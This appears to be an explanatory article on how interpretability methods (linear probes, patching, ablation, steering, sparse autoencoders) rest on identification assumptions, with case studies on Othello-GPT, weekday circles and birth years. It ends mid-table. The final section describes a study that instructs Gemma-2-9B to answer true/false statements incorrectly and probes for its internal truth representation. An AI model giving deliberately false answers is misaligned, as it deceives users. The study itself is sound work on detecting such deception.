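# Using disagreement between interpretability methods to find out which assumption has failed

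## What probes, patching and dictionary features measure, and what each assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. It is needed because engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the network's billions of numerical weights, which nobody can understand simply by reading them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods for finding out what the weights do.

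Many interpretability methods belong to one of three families. Probes read information out of a network. Patching, ablation and steering change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output. Sparse autoencoders split the network's internal activity into many parts, in the hope that each has a single meaning. All of these methods are imperfect, and they often give different answers to what looks like a single question, such as whether a language model uses the truth of a statement when generating text.

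A measurement supports a causal conclusion only under certain conditions, called its *identification assumptions*. If two methods are run correctly but give contradictory results, at least one of these assumptions is false for the network being studied, and a further experiment may show which. Finding the false assumption requires knowing what each method measures and what it assumes.

### Activations and the residual stream

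Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token position, called the *activation* and written $h$. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries.

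Each layer adds to a running total. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, and both results go on top of what was already there. Barez and colleagues write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ comes from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after the attention module has made its addition. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Applied from the bottom up, the formula gives the activation at any layer as the token's initial vector plus everything that every component has written since. (It leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which is roughly linear for any one input.)

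The total is a sum, so it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed. Because an activation $h$ is a point in a high-dimensional space, people tend to look for concepts as *directions* in that space. The amount of a direction $v$ in $h$ is the dot product $v^\top h$.

### Reading information out: the linear probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They might run a network on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, store the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fit the weights $W$ and $b$ so that

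$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

predicts the label as well as possible. The function $g$ turns the result into a probability, or leaves it alone if the target is a number such as a year. The network itself stays frozen. If the probe does well on statements outside its training set, the label is *decodable* at that layer.

A probe's high accuracy can reflect its flexibility more than the content of the activations. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe. They called the difference selectivity. A large difference is good evidence that the activations hold the label in an accessible form. It doesn't show that later layers use the label, since a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing.

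How one fits the probe also matters, more than one might guess. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derived the weight that a least-squares probe gives to each principal component of the activations (the principal components are uncorrelated directions of variation that together span the space):

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Without a penalty, a direction with variance 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the target, perhaps by chance, gets a weight of 10, while a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. When $\lambda/n$ is 0.01, the weights are roughly 0.1 and 0.5. An unpenalised probe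 can therefore decode well while pointing almost entirely along directions that the network does not use.

### Changing something and watching the output

*Activation patching* needs two inputs that differ in one respect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses pairs such as "The keys near the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and "The key near the cabinet", which should continue with "is". A researcher saves an activation from the plural sentence, runs the network on the singular one, and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. The network then completes the rest of its computation as usual.

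The usual measure of what happened is the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score that the network gives to a candidate next token before it converts scores into probabilities, so

$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \ell_{\text{are}}(x) - \ell_{\text{is}}(x)$$

is positive when the network favours the plural. Suppose LD is +4 on the plural sentence and −4 on the singular one, and the patch moves the singular run from −4 to +2. The patch has then recovered six of the eight points between the two sentences, or 75%. For any set of components $S$ and any output measure $M$, Barez and colleagues define the effect as

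$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $\tilde{h}_S$ is the replacement value. Patching can also be narrower than a whole activation. *Subspace patching* along a unit direction $v$ adds $(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$ to the activation in the base run, which transfers the amount of $v$ and leaves everything else alone.

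*Ablation* fits the same formula, with a replacement that removes the component's usual contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another random input. The choice can change the result, because dropping a component's output to 0 when it is normally around 50 drastically disrupts the later layers, even if the component carried nothing relevant to the task. In their account of earlier methods, Liu and Chen describe resampling as a way to keep tests close to the activations that a network produces naturally.

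A variant ties ablation to probing. Given a probe with weight vector $w$, *amnesic probing* subtracts the probe's direction from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and measures how much the network's performance suffers.

*Steering* adds a direction to the activation, whereas amnesic probing removes one. The steered activation is $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. It can also be a probe's weight vector.

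### Splitting activations into features: the sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder $E$ turns an activation into a long list of numbers $z = E(h)$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

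averaged over a large body of text. The left-hand term punishes bad rebuilding, and the right-hand term punishes having many or large entries in $z$. The list is longer than the activation itself, commonly four to eight times as long in a model's middle layers, so for a 4,096-number activation it might have 32,768 entries. Each entry is a *dictionary feature*, or latent. It has its own fixed direction in the decoder and, on each input, a strength. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages on which its strength is highest.

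The dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the *reconstruction error* $h - D(z)$ is the part it misses. Researchers usually report this error as the share of variance left unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Allowing fewer active features generally makes the error larger. An analysis that uses only the features leaves out this error, which may affect what the network does.

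### The quantity each method estimates and the question people ask of it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that interpretability researchers adopt the language of causal inference. They borrow the term *estimand* from statistics. An estimand is the quantity that would settle a question if it could be computed exactly. For each family of methods, they compare the estimand with the question people use the method to answer, and the two rarely match.

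| Method | What it estimates | What people use it to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How well a flat boundary in activation space separates the labels | Does the network represent this concept? |
| Activation patching, ablation | The average change in output when a component takes a chosen replacement value | Which components produce this behaviour? |
| Steering | How the output varies with the strength of an added direction | Is this direction the network's own variable for the concept? |
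| Sparse autoencoder | A set of directions that rebuilds activations cheaply and sparsely | What are the network's basic units of representation? |

Their framework is a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, or whether A goes along with B. The middle rung covers interventions, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals, or whether B would have been different on a particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not settle questions on a higher one. For example, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows an association. An earlier computation could feed the layer and the refusal separately, and the probe would score just as well.

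Even when an experiment provides the right kind of evidence for a claim, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues point out that when patching a component restores a behaviour, it shows that one route is sufficient, on average across the prompts tested. Another component might work equally well, so the experiment does not justify calling that route "the" circuit for the behaviour. Similarly, steering shows that an intervention can change behaviour, but the intervention may affect several concepts at once or work through a shortcut that the network does not normally use.

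In a set of 186 annotated claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers probably use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works.

### The assumptions behind each method

Going from the table's middle column to its right-hand column requires assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) urges researchers to disclose these assumptions and gives a numbered list of them for each family of methods.

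Activation patching rests on three assumptions. *Circuit completeness* means the components under test account for every causal route to the behaviour. *Pathway exclusivity* means the patch does not activate a dormant route, one that plays no part when the network runs normally. *Metric sufficiency* means the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. The logit difference between "are" and "is", for example, would not reveal that a patch had made "were" the most likely output. A large patching effect does not establish pathway exclusivity, because an effect produced through a dormant route could be just as large.

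Dictionary features require more demanding assumptions. The network must have a true set of basic features, and training must find that set rather than another that rebuilds the activations equally well (*basis recoverability*). The features must not break down into simpler ones (*atomicity*), and each must stand for a single concept (*monosemanticity*). The dictionary must also contain every feature that matters causally (*completeness*). Recoverability is the hardest to defend. As Joshi and colleagues note, one can mix the entries of $z$ in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get the same reconstruction. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but it does not guarantee a unique answer without further conditions on the data. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model and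 found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary had no counterpart in a smaller one.

Probing followed by ablation assumes *causal locality*, *intervention completeness* and *behavioural sufficiency*. Causal locality means that the concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace of the activation. Intervention completeness means that the ablation removes all of the concept's content. Behavioural sufficiency means that any change in behaviour comes from losing that concept and not from other damage caused by the ablation. If removing a probe's direction does not change behaviour, then either the network does not use the concept or a copy survived elsewhere, and the ablation alone cannot show which.

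Two more assumptions apply across the families of methods. One is *linearity*. Linear probes, steering vectors, subspace patches and dictionary features all treat a concept as a direction, or at most a flat subspace, that can be present in varying amounts. Barez and colleagues describe two versions of this linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weaker version covers only some concepts. They report substantial evidence against the strong version and conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings.

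Patching also assumes that an intervention leaves the network in a state it could reach on a natural input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to show how easily this fails. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, with coordinates measured from its centre. One activation is at the right-hand edge, $(r, 0)$, and another is at the top, $(0, r)$. Patching the horizontal coordinate of the first into the second gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so lies outside the disc, although both original activations were natural. Given enough patches, some will land outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

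An activation like this is *off-distribution*. Grant and colleagues measured the shift for patching along a mean difference, for a learned form of subspace patching and for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other. That alone does not invalidate a result. The shift is harmless for most claims about behaviour if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it does harm when it sets off computation that natural inputs never trigger. Its size is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

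### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu also checked how often papers state their assumptions. They chose ten papers on circuit discovery and activation patching, sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction (which matches parts of a network to the variables of a simple program). None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. The other four stated none. No paper included a full test that could have shown an assumption to be false, but three included partial tests. Five papers used a success metric, such as a circuit's faithfulness to the full model, in place of a causal argument.

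Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated sections. This result is weaker evidence than the larger sample suggests, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would seldom reveal a section in the body of a paper. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The original ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, and Lin and Liu do not offer them as an estimate for the whole field. Still, it is fair to conclude that well-known papers in several lines of work leave readers to reconstruct the assumptions themselves, which is usually the first step for anyone who finds a conflict between two published results.

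### A network with two numbers inside

A toy case shows how the methods can disagree. Let the activation have two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and let the label $y$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. On every input, $h_1 = y$, while $h_2$ is +1 or −1 independently of $y$. The output depends only on $h_2$, with $\mathrm{LD} = 3h_2$.

A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ predicts the label without error. Removing the probe's direction changes the activation to $(0, h_2)$ but leaves LD at $3h_2$, so the ablation has no effect on any input. Patching $h_1$ from a true statement into a false one also has no effect, but setting $h_2$ to zero changes LD from ±3 to 0.

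The probe detects the label in the activation, but the ablation shows that the output does not depend on it. Both results are correct. Someone who reported the probe's result as proof that the network "uses truth" would be misinterpreting it, but neither method has failed.

If we also set $h_2 = y$, the network holds the label twice, and its output, still $3h_2$, follows the truth perfectly. Two researchers each train a probe on this network. One gets weights $(1, 0)$, the other gets $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and both probes are always right. The first researcher removes the direction $(1, 0)$, which leaves $(0, y)$. LD does not change, so this researcher concludes that the output does not depend on truth. The second removes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which leaves $(0, 0)$. LD drops to zero, so the second researcher concludes that the output does depend on truth.

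This time the two results concern the same question about the same layer, and their conclusions cannot both be true. One more experiment shows that the failed assumption is intervention completeness. A new probe trained on the activations left after the first ablation will decode the label directly from $h_2$. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes this check systematic by repeatedly fitting a probe, removing its direction, and fitting another to what remains.

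In the doubled version, natural inputs produce only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so $(0, y)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ are all off-distribution states. Patching $h_1$ alone from a true statement into a false one produces $(1, -1)$. This is harmless in this network because the output is a multiple of $h_2$. But if the network also had a component that became active only when $h_1$ and $h_2$ differed, the same patch would change the output through a mechanism that no natural input activates.

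### A conflict, or two different questions?

Two results *conflict* when the claims they support cannot both be true if the assumptions behind both methods hold. One way to check is to state exactly what each result supports, using the terms in the middle column of the table, and ask whether both statements could be true of the same network. If they could, as with the first version of the toy network, the results do not conflict.

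Many reported mismatches are harmless in this way. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer, whose tokens are small patches of an image, to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained shapes with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations between images no longer changed the network's answer. These results are compatible because the patches still contain the count, but the network no longer uses them to determine its answer.

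The middle layers showed the reverse. Huang and Chang took an object that appeared in both a one-object and a two-object image, and copied its activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only weakly from image patches like this one. With more objects, the swaps raised the answer but often fell short of the true total. The image patches apparently carry a rough trace of the count while attention modules are still collecting it from many places at once, though Huang and Chang call this reading preliminary. If so, a weak probe and a strong patching effect at the same token are compatible here too.

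Emneby and colleagues report something closer to a real conflict between methods. They looked for the birth year of famous people in Llama-2-7B, using prompts that ended in "was born in 19", and measured the decade the model predicted. Earlier work had found a direction in such models that shifts the predicted year. An unpenalised probe decoded the year better than the other methods they compared. But when they replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with a second person's, the mean squared error relative to the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along a ridge-penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and swapping along a direction optimised for its effect on the output reduced it to 6.4.

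A researcher with only the unpenalised probe would have concluded that the model holds the birth year at this layer but doesn't use it there, while one with the optimised direction would have concluded that the model does use it. The failed assumption was that the direction from which a concept is easiest to decode is also the direction through which the model uses it, and the weight formula explains why it failed. Overfitting to a limited sample cannot fully explain the result, because Emneby and colleagues found the same thing in a toy transformer for which they could list every possible input up to a fixed length. There, the unpenalised probe's subspace lay at almost a right angle to the optimised one. The ridge probe agrees with the optimised direction partly because they chose the strength of its penalty by looking at which value worked best under intervention.

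## A game-playing network whose board state looked nonlinear

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board inside it. Two kinds of probe gave opposite results, and within a year other researchers had traced the conflict to the way the squares were labelled.

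The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations with 512 entries. It has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

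### Two probes, two answers

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation after each move. They compared a linear probe with a nonlinear one that has a hidden layer,

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The table gives the share of squares each probe got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

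| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Training the network made little difference to the linear probe's accuracy but greatly improved the nonlinear probe's. The nonlinear probe's much worse results on the untrained network show that its hidden layer alone could not compute the board from leftover traces of the moves.

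Since a probe can succeed on information that the network does not use, Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They used gradient descent to change the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for a chosen square switched to the other colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because later layers would otherwise get the old board state from unedited activations. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

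The network uses an internal representation of the board. If networks store concepts as directions, and "black", "white" and "empty" are the right concepts, a linear probe should have found that representation. It didn't, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Li and colleagues rejected the first and concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Relabelling the squares

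In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) rejected the second. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, not on the discs' colours. Nanda and colleagues relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move, and trained new linear probes on Li and colleagues' network. Accuracy at the best layer rose from about 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe reached with the old labels.

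The new directions also worked for editing. Adding a square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the network tracks ownership. The result also extends to other trained networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a network with a single layer.

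### Why a colour label defeats a linear probe

For a square with a disc on it, let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | $t$ | $m$ | $mt$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
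| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign and white when they differ, which is an exclusive-or relation. Suppose the activation holds $m$ and $t$ as two directions. A linear probe computes a score $am + bt + c$ and classifies the disc as black if the score is positive. Classifying both black rows correctly requires $a + b + c > 0$ and $-a - b + c > 0$, which add up to $c > 0$. The two white rows require $-a + b + c < 0$ and $a - b + c < 0$, which add up to $c < 0$. No weights can satisfy both conditions. If the four rows are equally common, ordinary probe training ends with $a = b = 0$, which is no better than chance.

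This also roughly predicts the linear probe's error rate. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and emptiness is easy to decode linearly because a square is full once its token has appeared. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. The actual error rates were a little lower, perhaps because some squares hold one colour more often than the other.

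A nonlinear probe escapes the problem because it can multiply. For values of ±1,

$$mt = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|m + t| - |m - t|\big),$$

and since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, four hidden units per square are enough. The nonlinear probe was probably working out the colour from ownership and turn, and the network may never have stored the colour at all. The untrained network could not have revealed this, because it has no ownership variable for the probe to multiply.

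Li and colleagues' edits succeeded because the turn is fixed during any one prediction, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. The edits were good evidence that the network uses a board, but they provided no evidence about how it stores one.

Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that holds the square of their distance. That neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, so whether the representation looks linear depends on which quantity is used as the label. If any failed linear probe can be blamed on the labels, the linearity assumption is hard to refute. The relabelling of Othello is convincing because the edits and the attention heads support it, in addition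 to the better probe score.

The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network uses a shortcut when the board is crowded. The training games matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That version can accept a move after one sequence of openings and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

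### When the probe does the computing

A nonlinear probe may beat a linear one because the labels don't match the network's own variables, because the network stores the concept in a curved or multi-dimensional shape, or because the probe computes the label itself. These explanations can overlap. In Othello, the labels didn't match the network's variables, and the mismatch was hard to see because the nonlinear probe did the last step of the computation.

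The standard way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself is to measure its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a *control task* with random labels. The main example in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) is part-of-speech tagging. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. A nonlinear probe's higher accuracy than a linear probe's therefore means little if its accuracy on random tags is higher by as much.

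A control task has to target the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Performance is measured in AUROC, where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of about 0.28 on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

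Control tasks also rely on an assumption, that the activations contain nothing that would help predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although by a different test it was the most selective. This is probably because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain the word. A low selectivity score can therefore result from an easy control task as well as from an overpowered probe.

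### Days of the week in a circle

Sometimes the label is fine and the shape is the problem. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day $d$ sits near the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

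in a plane inside the activation space. They call such a feature *irreducible*, meaning roughly that no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude, by contrast, might well be two separate features.

The circle lies in a flat plane, so a linear probe can recover its two coordinates, and Engels and colleagues accept that it is linear in that sense. It is not a single direction, though, and this limits what a linear classifier can do. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and found that activations moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. At an even split between two days, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller. Within this plane, the certain cases surround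 the uncertain ones, so no straight line separates them, although certainty is a perfectly natural label. A nonlinear probe would have no such trouble. (A linear probe on the full activation might still find certainty along some other direction.)

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the day's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. The model evidently uses the circle to identify the day, but this doesn't show that it does the sum by rotating around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Sheridan Feucht and colleagues find that Llama solves such problems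 with base-10 addition. The two findings could both be right if the model reads the day from the circle and then adds ordinary numbers.

It is also unclear whether the space between two days on the circle means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while steering by the same amount in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate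 states that happen to form a ring. They add that days are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour might turn out differently.

Linear probes can also find individual directions but miss the shape they form together. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication, in which a linear probe can find a direction for each digit. Together the digits form a prism with a five-sided base, arranged by whether they are odd or even and by their remainder after division by five. Ten separate probes would not reveal this arrangement.

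Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes often succeed because a transformer's output layer is linear, so any information that layer uses must lie along fixed directions. To test this, they replaced the output layer of a small transformer with a nonlinear one and trained the network on division modulo 97. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The probe's label was exactly what the network had to predict, so relabelling would not have closed the gap. The argument is weaker for the middle layers of a normal transformer, where MLPs can combine directions nonlinearly before anything reaches the output.

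### What a dictionary does with a circle

A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the weekday circle from two dictionary features, one for each axis, but both would have to be active for nearly every day. Engels and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty discourages this. The dictionary is more likely to learn many features that point to different parts of the circle. Someone who inspects them one at a time might find a "Monday" feature and a "Tuesday" feature without realizing that they belong to a larger structure.

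The circle is still recoverable. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping features with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and inspecting the results. In Mistral's layer 8, editing along the plane from the dictionary was slightly less effective (an average logit difference of −2.01, where lower is better) than editing along a plane from a trained probe (−2.58). When they applied both planes to layer 6, the probe's plane had almost no effect (0.029), while the dictionary's still gave −2.32. The probe had apparently fitted details of the layer it was trained on.

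### Dictionary features on the Othello board

Othello allows a stricter comparison because the correct board is known at every move. An early search looked for single dictionary features that matched single square states, such as "white disc on C4". It found matches for only 33 of the 192 states, according to *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*. The linear probes indicate that the network represents more of the board than this result alone would suggest.

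Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, showed that much of the disagreement comes from expecting one feature per square. They trained over 500 dictionaries on Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. *Coverage* takes the best feature for each square state and averages their scores. *Board reconstruction* takes every feature that, when active, is right about some square state at least 95% of the time, and combines them to rebuild the board. Both use the F1 score, which penalises false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.

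| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features encode nearly the whole board, but few of them correspond to one square. Some are active only for a particular arrangement of several discs. When such a feature is active, each of those discs is reliably present, but the feature is inactive on most other boards where they occur. Sparsity favours these features because it favours using one active feature instead of three. Absorption, which affects dictionaries trained on language models, is a related problem. Karvonen and colleagues also found that features usually represent discs relative to the player to move, as the relabelled probes do. To avoid the exclusive-or problem, they used only activations from just before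 white's moves, where colour and ownership coincide.

Even the 192 probe directions may not be the best description of the board. Lee and colleagues built a probe from one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared rule for combining them. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a generic method gave only 85% accuracy, so the directions share a structure that a list of them doesn't show. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network builds the board this way.

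Dictionary features are more useful than raw activations for some purposes. Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and tried to detect them without labels by measuring how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. Their detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on features from the best of eight types of dictionary. Some of that gain may come from picking the best of eight. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves accurately, but they need someone to specify in advance what counts as illegal.

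## A truth probe that reads features the model barely uses

In Othello-GPT, adding the relabelled probe's directions to the activations changed the predicted moves, so the network uses what the probe reads. The evidence is less clear for a truth probe in a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that removing the probe's whole direction often changes the model's answer, but removing the dictionary features most closely aligned with that direction rarely does.

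Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, true and false statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token of each prompt. Their probe, which Lennart Bürger and colleagues designed in 2024, is a single direction $w$. They found it by regressing the activations on two labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether it contains a negation. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

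### Two rankings of the same features

A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features rebuilds each activation as roughly $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in the decoder. The probe's score therefore splits into one term per feature:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They then ranked the same features by their influence on the answer, measured as the average size of $\partial M / \partial f_i$, where $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". This derivative is how quickly $M$ changes when the feature's strength, $f_i$, changes slightly.

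The two top-16 lists shared 2 features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. Random lists would share about 0.02 and 2.4 on average, so the rankings are related, but weakly.

To compare the features' effects, Tiwari and colleagues removed sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each one from the activation, then let the model finish its computation. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output doesn't explain the flips.

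### What the ablations support

The comparison is biased towards the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their effect on the answer. These features might have outperformed the probe-only features even if the probe's ranking had added nothing. A fair test would ablate features that rank high by gradient but low by the probe. They did not ablate such a set, but they came close by ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients, only 2 of which are in the probe's top 16. The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features in each set.

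| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
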